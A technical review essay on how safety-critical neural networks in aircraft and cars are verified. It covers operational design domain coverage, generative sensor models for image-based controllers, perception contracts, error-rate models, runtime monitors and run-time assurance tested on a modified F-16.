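Most systems depend on more than five conditions. Twenty conditions with ten values each give 10²⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. Yet the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to show that they have covered the whole *operational design domain* (ODD), the documented conditions for which a system is designed.

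*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make the task smaller. The developer merges related conditions, removes combinations that are impossible or harmless, and divides the rest into bins. The developer then lists the bins that no test scenario has entered and designs new scenarios to fill them. The operational design domain (ODD) counts as covered when the list is empty.

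They tried this on vertical collision avoidance. With 100 bins for height difference, 32 for each of the two vertical speeds, 60 for time and 9 for the previous advisory, there were 55,296,000 combinations. The team reduced this to 192,000 by putting all previous advisories into one bin and doing the same for the intruder's vertical speed, which their scenarios held fixed.

Next came the physics. The scenarios assumed an intruder in level flight and an aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. A near mid-air collision requires a height difference of at most 100 feet. With τ seconds to go, the greatest height difference that can still lead to one is

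h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet

where 1,500 is the limit of the ODD. At 10 seconds this gives 633 feet, so the team dropped all larger height differences at that time. They also dropped encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations.

The team had about 1.97 million recorded states from earlier work, but these fell into only 2,001 of the 76,416 bins, or 2.62%. The low figure is unsurprising because the scenarios had not been designed for coverage, but it shows that the amount of data is a poor measure of completeness.

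The reductions need as much scrutiny as the final percentage. Most of the reduction, from 55 million to 192,000, came from ignoring two variables. One was the previous advisory, which Stefani and colleagues reason keeps advice consistent over time and is not part of the encounter's geometry. But in the vertical networks that Teuber and colleagues checked, the previous advisory determined which network gave the advice, and only two of the eight networks passed. A developer who put all eight into one bin could fill it with tests of a safe network and never test an unsafe one.

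Similarly, leaving out aircraft that are moving apart is harmless only if the network doesn't reverse the aircraft's direction, and Teuber and colleagues found a network that ordered a descent right after a climb. The reasoning behind the height limit is sounder, but it also depends on its assumptions. If the aircraft can descend at 6,000 feet per minute, the limit at 10 seconds is 1,100 feet instead of 633.

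A covered bin is also much weaker evidence than a checked box, because a single scenario covers the bin however the network behaved. Stefani and colleagues accept this and call coverage "necessary but not sufficient" for safety.

### Deriving the domain from data

All this assumes that someone can write down the ODD. Experts can often give limits for single conditions but struggle to specify how they combine, especially when weather is involved. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) therefore derives the ODD from recorded operations.

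Their method gives each recorded state xᵢ a score αᵢ(x), which is 1 at that state and falls towards 0 with distance. The scores combine as

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

and a state x belongs to the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. If two recorded states give x scores of 0.5 and 0.6 and the others give nothing, the total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Isolated states get narrower scores than states in a dense cluster, so a single odd recording doesn't extend the ODD very far. The developer sets the threshold with recordings held back for the purpose, so that it excludes no more than a chosen share of genuine operating states.

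A simpler alternative is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data, so it also includes any gap in the middle. When the team declared one region of the VCAS data off-limits, the hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the test points from that region. The new method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% after the team supplied examples of off-limits states.

The derived ODD, however, left out much of the valid domain. With a threshold meant to exclude at most 10% of states like those recorded, it contained only 59% of the test points inside the known VCAS domain and 46% for HCAS, because the recorded flights had never entered large parts of either domain. Excluding valid states is a cautious error, but it means that the boundary describes past flights rather than the conditions the aircraft may meet next.

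The team acknowledges that the boundary encloses conditions that occur often in the recordings, including any dangerous ones. The method can suggest a region in which to prove a property of a network, but the region carries no guarantee until someone completes the proof.

Airbus Protect and two other French organisations encountered the same difficulty in a two-year research project for EASA. In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues (2024) tested ways to judge whether a data set is complete (covers all the relevant cases) and representative (contains them in realistic proportions). They applied these methods to transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and ACAS Xu. They concluded that all the methods "remain fuzzy in the information they provide" and need expert analysis, and that no single method is enough.

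They argue persuasively that we can measure completeness objectively only if we already know the full extent of what can happen. We know this for a table of distances and angles, but nobody has a list of every dent that lightning or a ground vehicle could leave on an aircraft.

Completeness and representativeness also conflict. If fog occurs on one approach in a thousand, a representative set of 10,000 pictures contains ten with fog, probably too few to train a network on. Adding more foggy pictures helps with the rare case but makes the set less representative. Galibert and colleagues would use the ODD to decide the balance, so the solution again depends on writing a good ODD.

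### Human descriptions and numerical inputs

ISO/IEC 24029-2 defines a domain as the possible inputs to a network, "characterized by attributes of the environment". The definition links the inputs, which are numbers, to attributes that a person would describe, such as the size of a face or the angle of a camera.

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a University of York position paper presented at the SAFECOMP conference on computer safety, Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue that the two don't fit together. They accept that written operating conditions work well for ordinary equipment. Engineers design a part for a temperature range, and a thermometer can detect when the temperature leaves that range. A human operator also understands the conditions in roughly the way the designers did.

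A neural network has no such understanding. Its developers may describe its domain as city streets in daylight with light rain, but the network operates on arrays of numbers, and the boundary between those it handles well and those it handles badly need not be one that a person would draw. The network may handle fog well, though drivers find it hard, and handle some ordinary-looking wall badly. More detailed descriptions and more training data reduce the mismatch, but Ryan and McDermid think that relying on them too heavily produces false confidence, because developers test the variations that people find difficult.

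In one of their examples, a widely used object detector labelled a picture of street art on a building as a bus. A painted wall on a city street fits almost any written description of city driving, so the picture shows that a network can fail on an input that fits the human description, though a single picture can't show how often this happens.

Their other example is harder to interpret. In 2018, an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The system kept changing its classification of her, but by their account it also lost track of her path and failed to warn a distracted safety driver, so the mismatch between descriptions was at most part of the cause.

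The York objection has little force for collision avoidance, because an engineer can write a distance of 5,000 feet in a specification and the network receives the same number as an input. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues make use of this when they choose between two kinds of ODD that earlier work had produced for such systems, one listing the network's inputs and the other listing conditions like weather, time of day and the pilot's reaction time. They treat the two as equivalent in the respects that matter and adopt the list of inputs.

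That step is mostly sound for showing that the network matches its table, but less sound for showing that the aircraft avoid each other. A pilot who takes ten seconds to react can spoil good advice, and reaction time is not an input to the network. The system also assumes that every intruder broadcasts its position by radio, so an aircraft with a faulty transmitter could appear to be at a valid grid point that is not its true position. Because the inputs are physically meaningful, people can state such premises precisely, but only if they think of them.

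This reply fails for images. According to the ISO/IEC standard, developers can specify properties over all inputs when each input has a meaning, as in air traffic collision avoidance. A single pixel has no such meaning. A box of pixel values wide enough to contain every rainy picture would consist mostly of pictures of nothing, for which any useful property would be false or meaningless.

Developers therefore use local properties, which cover a small region around one picture. In the standard's example, the region contains every rotation of a correctly classified car by up to 5 degrees. Such proofs do what a clause in the standard's verification chapter calls "covering parts of the input domain". Galibert and colleagues found that most robustness properties that can be proved today are local, except for networks with few inputs. A draft companion standard, ISO/IEC 24029-3, proposes complementing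 proofs with statistical methods, which can explore a wide range of conditions, though only by sampling.

Dividing the domain into categories doesn't solve the problem either. A developer could divide driving into categories such as "light rain, dusk, two-lane road" and make sure that each contains a test picture. But two pictures in one category can differ in every pixel, and a correct answer on one doesn't prove that the network will get the other right. Stefani and colleagues concede that, although their own method covers the written conditions, a network may still treat similar inputs very differently or very different inputs alike.

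Ryan and McDermid instead propose starting with a human description of the domain, then examining the trained network to find the domain in which it really works, and looking for safety measures to deal with the gaps. This would require translating the network's internal workings into terms that a safety engineer can use, and they are unsure how feasible that is. Retraining would add to the difficulty, since the network's real domain could change each time.

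Complete checking therefore works best where the inputs are few and physical and a trusted reference gives the right answer for each. Camera images meet none of these conditions. A developer needs a mathematical model of how the camera turns a scene into an image to connect "light rain at dusk" to the pixel arrays it can produce. A proof can then start from the scene.

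## The view that the proof should cover the sensor as well as the network

To start a proof from the scene, a developer needs to state which images the scene can produce. Setting limits for each pixel, known as an input box, doesn't work because it lets the pixels vary independently. A runway's centreline is dashed, so as the aircraft rolls forward, a pixel near the middle sometimes shows white paint and sometimes grey asphalt, and the box has to allow both. With enough variation in light and paint, the box for an aircraft two metres left of the centreline would overlap the box for an aircraft two metres right of it. No network could then pass verification, because an image in both boxes would have to produce both a right turn and a left turn.

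*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives a similar example from driving. All the images that a particular program can generate for a car 5 metres ahead form a precise set, but nobody can mathematically define the set of all images with a car 5 metres ahead, because such images depend on the weather, the look of the car and everything else on the road.

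The program is a *sensor model*, written g(s, z). The state s describes the situation, such as the aircraft's position and heading, and z is a short list of numbers for everything else that affects the picture. If g is itself a neural network, the developer can feed its output into the controller C. The verifier then checks a single network, C(g(s, z)), with a handful of inputs instead of hundreds or thousands of pixels. The verified domain becomes a box of values of s and z.

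The braking car's half-metre limit on sensor error is already a simple sensor model, g(s, z) = s + z, where s is the true distance and z is an error between −0.5 and 0.5 metres.

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, tried early on to include an image sensor in the proof. They trained one network to draw a 16 by 16 pixel picture of a lane marker from the car's distance and angle to it, then tried to prove that a second network could recover the distance from the picture to within 0.25 metres. They divided the distances and angles into 400 cells. In 208 hours, their solver proved that the second network was this accurate throughout 218 cells, found errors in 56 and could not settle the other 126.

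Each error came with a distance and an angle, so an engineer could place a real car at that position and see whether the error occurs. The proofs are harder to check this way, since they cover infinitely many pictures. Serrano and colleagues call them correct "modulo the learned decoder", meaning they hold for the pictures the first network generates.

### The taxiing study

Katz and colleagues applied the idea to a closed loop in their aircraft-taxiing study. They took 10,000 pictures in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, with the aircraft up to 11 metres from the centreline and pointing up to 30 degrees away from it. All the pictures came from one 200-metre stretch of runway 04 at Grant County International Airport, starting about 300 metres down the runway.

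Their sensor model was a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In a GAN, one network (the generator) is trained to produce pictures that a second network, trained at the same time, can't tell from the training pictures. The generator received the aircraft's position and heading as s, plus two random numbers between −1 and 1 as z. The team didn't assign these two numbers a meaning, but hoped they would capture whatever changes as the aircraft moves along the runway, such as whether the camera sees a dash or a gap.

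The generator was too complex for most verifiers, so the team trained a simpler network to copy its pictures. That network drew odd-looking pictures when z was close to its limits, so the team restricted both numbers in z to between −0.8 and 0.8. This restriction made the proof easier by shrinking the verified domain.

The team then divided positions and headings into 16,384 cells and calculated the possible steering commands in each, over all permitted values of z. They checked two properties:

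- The aircraft never leaves the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centreline. This held from any position on the runway if the aircraft pointed roughly along it. The exceptions were near the edge, with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn.
- The controller guides the aircraft towards the centre. From any starting point on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft was in a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stayed there.

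Both results apply only to images the generator can produce. It was trained on images of one stretch of one simulated runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. The proof therefore doesn't cover another stretch of the same runway, the same stretch in the evening, or another airport. The controller may well work in all three cases. The preprocessing cancels uniform changes in brightness, so the time of day may often make little difference, but it would not cancel a long shadow across the centreline.

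Strictly, the proof may not even cover the 10,000 training pictures, because the generator is unlikely to reproduce any of them exactly.

### When the result transfers to a real camera

The result can still apply to pictures that the generator only approximates. Let A(s) be the range of commands that the closed-loop proof allows for in state s, and let e be a distance between images. Two conditions are enough:

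1. For every state s and every real image o that the camera can produce there, some permitted z satisfies ‖o − g(s, z)‖ ≤ e.
2. For every state s and every permitted z, the controller's command lies in A(s) for all images within e of g(s, z).

Suppose the real aircraft is in state s and the camera produces image o. The first condition guarantees that o is within e of some generated image, and the second guarantees that the controller's command for o is in A(s). The closed-loop proof covers every state that a command in A(s) can lead to, so it covers the aircraft's next state. The same argument applies to each later image, perhaps with a different z. The real aircraft therefore stays on the runway, provided it moves as the motion model predicts.

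In the braking example, suppose the real sensor can be up to 0.2 metres further off than the model allows, so e = 0.2. Readings can then differ from the true distance by up to 0.7 metres, and the guarantee covers true distances from 5.7 to 19.3 metres instead of 5.5 to 19.5.

A larger e makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. Katz and colleagues proved the case e = 0 and left pixel noise to future work. They mention an earlier study that found sequences of noisy images that made a network steer the aircraft off the runway, so the second condition cannot be taken for granted in this task.

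They measure the first condition with recall, the share of training pictures that lie within a chosen distance of a generated picture. They used a verifier to find the generated picture nearest to each training picture. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the summed squares of the pixel differences, so changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. Recall is a good way to compare generators. One candidate that had learned to draw only the gaps between dashes scored clearly worse.

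Recall can't establish the first condition, which is about every real image. Recall was also measured on the pictures the generator had learned from. Fresh pictures would be a better test, but even if 10,000 random ones all lay within e, that would only justify 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such pictures lie further away. The controller uses one picture per second, so an hour of taxiing could still include a picture that the proof doesn't cover. A patch of tyre rubber could cause several in a row. Pictures from one runway also don't provide this figure for another runway.

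### From GANs to world models

Later work improved both the verifiers and the sensor models. Cai and colleagues kept the taxiing generator and made the analysis less pessimistic. The original method found the range of steering commands for each cell and combined its extremes with the extremes of position and heading, even where these could not occur together. Cai and colleagues instead analysed the network and the aircraft's motion together, which they call composition. The original method also rounded the result outwards to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues joined several steps into one large network and rounded only at the end, which they call unrolling. With both changes, the region where the aircraft settles shrank from 661 cells to 240.

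They also introduced an emergency-braking benchmark, in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The state consists of the distance between them, up to 60 metres, and the car's speed, up to 30 metres per second. They divided this state space into 10,000 cells. The car's controller uses 20 images per second, and the sensor model is a generative adversarial network (GAN) with four latent variables.

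Rounding to whole cells makes the analysis greatly overestimate how far the car can move. A car 60 metres away that creeps forward at 0.3 metres per second covers 1.5 centimetres between pictures, but the analysis has to treat the whole 60-centimetre neighbouring cell as reachable. After enough steps, the car appears able to hit the obstacle. Analysing one step at a time proved no cell safe, while analysing three steps together proved 2,669 safe. Simulations found crashes in another 3,463 cells, which left 3,868, or 38.7%, unresolved. With only five pictures per second, the analysis rounded less often and left 3.5% unresolved, although the car braked slightly worse.

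In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (December 2025) blame the z variables for much of the remaining difficulty. Since a GAN's z has no physical meaning, nobody knows what range it should have, and a wide range includes pictures that the camera would never take. Their sensor model has no z and produces exactly one picture for each state. On a braking car and three standard control tasks, the calculated range for the safety margin was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

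Some of that improvement comes from variation that the model leaves out. If the model produces one image per state, every difference between that state's appearance at noon and at dusk has to fit within e. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the model may handle large changes in lighting poorly, and that their certificates hold only for the loop that contains the model.

Their training method suggests a better way to state the transfer condition. It rewards the model for producing images that lead the controller to the same action as the real ones, since an error in the background may not matter. One could require the controller's actions on the real and modelled images to differ by at most some amount η, and widen A(s) by η. For the braking car, the average difference on test images was 0.025, on a scale where 1 is full braking. The proof would need the largest difference over all real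 images, which can't be found by testing a sample of them.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (September 2026) restore z but give it a physical meaning. In their colour model of the braking scene, z is the height of the sun, from the horizon to directly overhead. The state determines the geometry of the picture, and z mainly rescales and shifts its brightness and colour. Training the model on simulated drives with known sun heights took about half a minute.

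They compared its pictures with simulator frames that they had kept out of its training:

| Task | Sensor model | Parameters | Pixel error (0 is perfect) | Structural similarity (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | world model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | world model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
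| Braking, colour | GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | world model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The colour comparison somewhat favours the world model, which received the true height of the sun for each frame, while the GAN's z stayed at the middle of its range. The taxiing comparison favours the GAN, because it had trained on the test frames.

Akinwande and colleagues also built a stronger verification procedure. It first searches for a crash in simulation. If it finds none, it calculates forwards from the starting cell, splitting the cell where the bounds are too loose. For cells that remain unresolved, it also calculates backwards from a collision to find the states that could lead to one, and tries to show that the car never enters them.

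| | Greyscale GAN, Cai and colleagues | Greyscale GAN, Akinwande and colleagues | Colour world model, Akinwande and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells proved safe | 2,669 | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Cells with a crash | 3,463 | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Cells unresolved | 3,868 | 0 | 1,825 |
| Computing time (GPU-hours) | 374 | 1,043 | 550 |

The procedure settled the entire greyscale benchmark and over 80% of the colour version, for which nobody had reported results before. It had analysed only three of the colour cells that remained unsettled.

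The number of crashes is large mostly because of the physical limits on braking. The benchmark's brakes slow the car by at most 7.93 metres per second squared, so a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop. Even full braking from the first moment would not prevent a crash in about 31.5% of the state space.

The complete greyscale result uses the old GAN, whose images resemble the real frames least. The colour result uses the better sensor model, but it replaces the benchmark's distance-estimating network with a simpler one because verifiers still handle the original design poorly. The simpler network's average error was 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 for the original. Nobody has yet verified the benchmark's own colour controller with the better sensor model.

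"For every height of the sun" is a claim an engineer can understand, unlike "for every z between −0.01 and 0.01". But the proof covers the sun's height only because someone chose to include it. All the training frames came from one simulated town, and z does not include rain, fog or a dirty lens. If a developer added a variable for rain, the proof would cover rain as the simulator renders it, over the range the developer picked. As with the grids for collision avoidance, the calculation does not show whether the list of conditions is complete.

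Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces. The model's pixel error indicates how hard it would be to supply one. An error of 0.118 over the 3,072 colour values of a 32 by 32 picture is a distance of about 6.5, the same as switching 14 pixels from black to white. An e of that size might allow images in which a distant car has disappeared, and no controller could brake correctly for those. A transfer condition based on actions looks more promising than one based on pixels.

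### Geometry, error limits and error rates

A developer can also represent the sensor without training a network to draw pictures. Each approach adds a different premise:

| What represents the sensor | Premise |
|---|---|
| A trained image generator | every real image is close enough to one it can draw |
| The geometry of a camera | the object has a known shape and is fully in view, and image noise stays within a limit |
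| A limit on the perception network's error | the error stays within the limit in all conditions of use |
| Measured rates of each error | the test data are representative, and errors depend only on the current state and condition |

Geometry can describe a camera's image of a simple object. A point X metres to the side of a camera and Z metres in front of it appears at a distance fX/Z from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) use such formulas to calculate the black-and-white image of a flat object, such as a stop sign or a runway marking, from any camera position. They then train a network to estimate the camera's position and angle from the image, and certify a maximum error.

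Their certificate includes a limit, e, on how much the real image may differ from the calculated one. Different camera positions must also give different images. A plain square sign looks the same after a quarter turn, so the method has to exclude such ambiguous angles. In a test with an event camera, which records changes in brightness, the estimates for a traffic sign stayed within the certified error. A sign half covered in snow would violate the certificate's assumptions, and there is no comparable formula for what a pedestrian looks like.

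*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines a *perception contract* as a rule M that gives, for each true state x, a set M(x) of estimates that the perception network may return. The rule does not refer to the image. It must meet two conditions. *Conformance* means that the network's estimate is in M(x) in every state and environment considered. *Correctness* means that the controller's action keeps the system within a safe set of states, whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives. The braking car's half-metre limit on sensor error is a contract of this kind.

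Researchers can prove correctness because it involves only the controller and the vehicle's motion, but they check conformance on data because it involves the real camera and the weather. *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (2022), for example, fits the permitted errors to samples from a drone simulator and gives contracts for five levels of fog. Because a contract's premise is in metres or degrees, an engineer can still test it by comparing the network's estimates with those of a more accurate instrument.

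Samples can also limit the error at points between them if we further assume a maximum rate at which the error changes. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (2022) adds a margin based on that rate to the largest error in the training data. Suppose the largest sampled error is 0.3 metres, every state is within half a metre of a sample, and the error changes by at most 0.2 metres for each metre moved. Then the error never exceeds 0.4 metres. This works between neighbouring positions on the same road, but nobody knows how fast the error can change between a clear day and fog.

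Miao and colleagues studied a simulated cruise control whose networks estimate the distance to the car ahead and the position in the lane. For each estimate, their method lists the true states that could have produced it, given environmental factors chosen by experts, and acts on the most dangerous one. In 45 scenarios where the original system had become unsafe, the method kept the car safe in 33, and trips took 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the other 12 to a contract that did not fully conform, which means the list could omit the true state. In that case, acting on the most dangerous state listed may not help.

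The last approach allows for the network's mistakes by counting them. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway. They divided the possible positions and headings into 15 states and recorded how often the network mistook each state for another in a table called a confusion matrix. Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. Combining these probabilities with the controller and a model of the aircraft's motion gives the probability that the aircraft will stray too far from the centreline.

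They made separate tables for bright and dark images, because the network estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. If the aircraft starts on the centreline and pointing straight ahead with a probability of at least 90%, the worst-case probability of failure over 40 steps is:

| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| bright throughout | 3.0% |
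| bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| dark throughout | 55.1% |
| all images in one table | 30.7% |

The combined figure for all images would mislead an operator both by day and by night. The numbers are rough because the model of the aircraft is very simple, and Watson and colleagues advise taking them "with a grain of salt".

They also prove a rule for lighting that changes unpredictably. If the probability of failure in one 20-step period is at most ε, whether the period is bright or dark, then over k periods in any order it is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. The rule requires each period to leave the aircraft in a good enough position to start the next. With their value of ε = 0.306, the limit reaches 67% after three periods. The rule covers any sequence of bright and dark periods, but images taken at dusk may resemble neither the bright set nor the dark set.

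The calculation also assumes that errors at successive steps are independent, given the state and the lighting. Under this assumption, a network that misreads a given state 10% of the time has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making five such errors in a row. But if the errors come from a smear that is on the lens during one trip in ten and causes the same error throughout the trip, the chance of five in a row is 1 in 10.

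## The view that the premises should be monitored during operation

A smear on a car's camera lens does less harm if the car can detect it and stop relying on the camera. A *runtime monitor* is a component that checks during operation whether a premise of the proof still holds. When it reports that the premise has failed, a *fallback* takes over, such as a simpler controller, another system or a person.

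With a good monitor, the proof does not have to cover every condition the car may meet. Suppose the network is safe whenever the premise holds, the monitor reports every failure of the premise in time, and the fallback is safe from the moment it takes over. Then the car is safe throughout, even if the proof covers only dry roads in daylight. Nobody has to model rain, fog and snow, because the monitor only needs to detect that conditions differ from those in the proof. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, also start from the view that safety claims apply only within the operational design domain (ODD), so it is important to know when the system leaves it.

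In the braking car, a monitor could check that each reading is between 5 and 20 metres. It would catch readings of 3 and 60 metres but miss a false reading of 15, which a second distance sensor could catch. If neither sensor is ever wrong by more than half a metre, their readings can't differ by more than a metre, so a larger difference proves that a premise has failed. The sensors could still agree when the premise is false, since heavy spray could cause the same error in both.

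### What a monitor can check

Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector to show three ways an input can cause trouble. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign is within the ODD, but the training pictures may include too few examples of it. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that was in its training data.

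Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sort monitors along similar lines in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. Some monitors check the operating conditions, and could use the car's position to rule out China. Some look for inputs unlike the training data (*out-of-distribution* inputs), and could catch the rare sign. Others try to predict the network's errors directly. Dario and colleagues stress that unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error, because a network can handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on some familiar ones.

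The simplest monitors set limits on the input. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) suggest checking a picture's average brightness, contrast and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean. The monitor should measure these before any preprocessing, because a dark picture rescaled to normal brightness would pass a later brightness check without recovering its lost detail.

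A monitor can also measure how far an input is from the training data. Developers usually compare short descriptions of the pictures, such as values from inside the network, rather than raw pixels. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far these values are from the training average, and gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. A monitor can also use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress a picture into a few numbers and then rebuild it. If the autoencoder rebuilds a picture badly, the picture is probably unlike those in the training data.

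Other monitors record the range of each internal neuron's values during training and raise an alarm when a value later falls outside it. Checking the network's own confidence takes even less computation. A classifier usually gives each possible answer a score, with the scores adding up to 1, and a low top score can serve as a warning.

Some operating conditions can be measured directly, for example with a rain sensor or satellite positioning. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes a monitor for such conditions that is being developed at the German Aerospace Center. It works from a machine-readable ODD and is tested in simulated rain, snow, fog and changing daylight. Such a monitor is easy to understand, but it checks only the conditions on its list, and Ryan and McDermid's doubts about whether such lists match a network's real limits apply here too.

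Finally, a monitor can check where the vehicle is going instead of checking the network's input. Cima and colleagues describe a taxiing system from 2020 in which a neural network finds the runway centreline. The monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show that it has strayed too far, or if a conventional vision algorithm's estimate of the centreline differs greatly from the network's. It can also stop the aircraft if an autoencoder flags the image as unfamiliar, but the designers did not trust the autoencoder enough to rely on it for safety.

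### The neuron ranges of an Audi network

Neuron ranges can also define the verified domain, so that the monitor directly checks a premise of the proof. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) tried this on an Audi network that was a standby for another system. The network takes a camera image and outputs the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face there.

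One property they wanted was that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right. Since limits on pixel values can't express "the road bends right", Cheng and colleagues started the proof near the end of the network:

1. They chose a layer close to the output and recorded the values of its neurons for the training pictures, which came from a stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany.
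2. They enclosed these values in a polyhedron, a flat-sided shape with one dimension per neuron.
3. They trained a small second network, the *characterizer*, to tell from the same neuron values whether the road bends right.
4. A verifier searched the polyhedron for a point at which the characterizer answers yes and the remaining layers steer far left. Finding none proves the property for the whole polyhedron.
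5. In the car, a monitor would calculate the same neuron values for each new picture and raise an alarm if they fall outside the polyhedron.

The simplest polyhedron is a box that bounds each neuron by its lowest and highest recorded values. The box was often too loose, so the team sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. Suppose three training pictures give two neurons the values (0.1, 0.2), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.8). The box allows the pair (0.1, 0.8), which is far from all three. The tighter polyhedron excludes it, because the second value minus the first is 0.7, and in the training pictures that difference was always between −0.1 and 0.1.

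With this method, the team proved that the network never steers far left on a right-hand bend as long as the monitor raises no alarm. They could not prove that it never steers straight ahead there, and suspected that the network itself was the cause.

The combined claim is precise. For every picture, at least one of these statements is true:

- the monitor raises an alarm
- the characterizer answers that the road does not bend right
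- the network does not steer far left.

This holds for pictures of snow or of a road in another country, because the proof covers every point in the polyhedron, whatever picture produced it. The proof does not establish that the characterizer is right about the road. Cheng and colleagues first assume that it always is, then allow for a probability γ that the road bends right and the characterizer misses it, which reduces the guarantee to a probability of 1 − γ. But a γ measured on the A9 is weak evidence for its value on a mountain road at night. If an unfamiliar scene falls inside the polyhedron and the characterizer misses the bend, the network could steer far left without triggering an alarm or contradicting the theorem.

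An unfamiliar scene can easily produce neuron values inside the polyhedron, because the polyhedron contains many points between the recorded ones and very different pictures can produce the same values. In the braking network, both ReLUs return 0 at every distance from 5 to 20 metres. A monitor on those two values would flag a reading of 3 metres, where one ReLU returns 2, but it could not distinguish 6 metres from 19, or a correct reading of 15 metres from an incorrect one.

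Large networks also discard information that doesn't affect their output. When Cheng and colleagues tried to train a characterizer to detect traffic in neighbouring lanes, it did little better than chance, because the late layers retained almost no information about that traffic. A monitor that reads the same layers would probably also miss something strange in the next lane. Cima and colleagues state the general rule that unfamiliar data can still have a familiar summary, although an unfamiliar summary does show that the data are unfamiliar.

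### Run-time assurance

In *run-time assurance*, a monitor watches how a complex controller affects the vehicle, and a simple, trusted controller takes over when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) stresses that this works regardless of what is inside the complex controller, which can be a neural network or a human pilot.

The aviation standard for this design is ASTM F3269, first published for unmanned aircraft. Cima and colleagues describe the design in the 2017 version as having four parts: the complex function, a safety monitor, a switch, and a recovery function that restores safety. If developers build the last three to established assurance standards, the complex function does not have to meet them. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying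 advanced controllers.

The idea has a good record in fighter aircraft. The F-16's automatic ground-collision system, which contains no neural network, rolls the aircraft level and pulls up when it predicts a crash. It had by then been credited with saving 13 pilots since 2014.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a newer version on VISTA, a modified F-16. Their system needs a model of the aircraft's motion, a function h that is negative when the aircraft breaks a limit, and a backup manoeuvre such as returning to level flight. It also needs a small set of states in which the backup manoeuvre can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. A second function, h_b, is at least zero in that set. For the current state x, the system simulates the backup manoeuvre for the next T seconds and calculates

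h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ(T, x)), min h(φ(t, x)) for 0 ≤ t ≤ T }

where φ(t, x) is the predicted state after t seconds of the manoeuvre. If h_I(x) is at least zero, the aircraft can still escape without breaking a limit on the way. As this margin shrinks, the system gradually mixes the pilot's commands with those of the backup manoeuvre, until the backup has full control.

In fourteen test scenarios over five flights, the system kept the aircraft within its acceleration, altitude and location limits, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The tests show that the system works on a real aircraft with a human pilot, but they did not involve a neural network or a camera. Fourteen successes are too few to establish a low failure rate, so confidence that the system works in rare cases has to come from the theory, which assumes that the model of motion is accurate.

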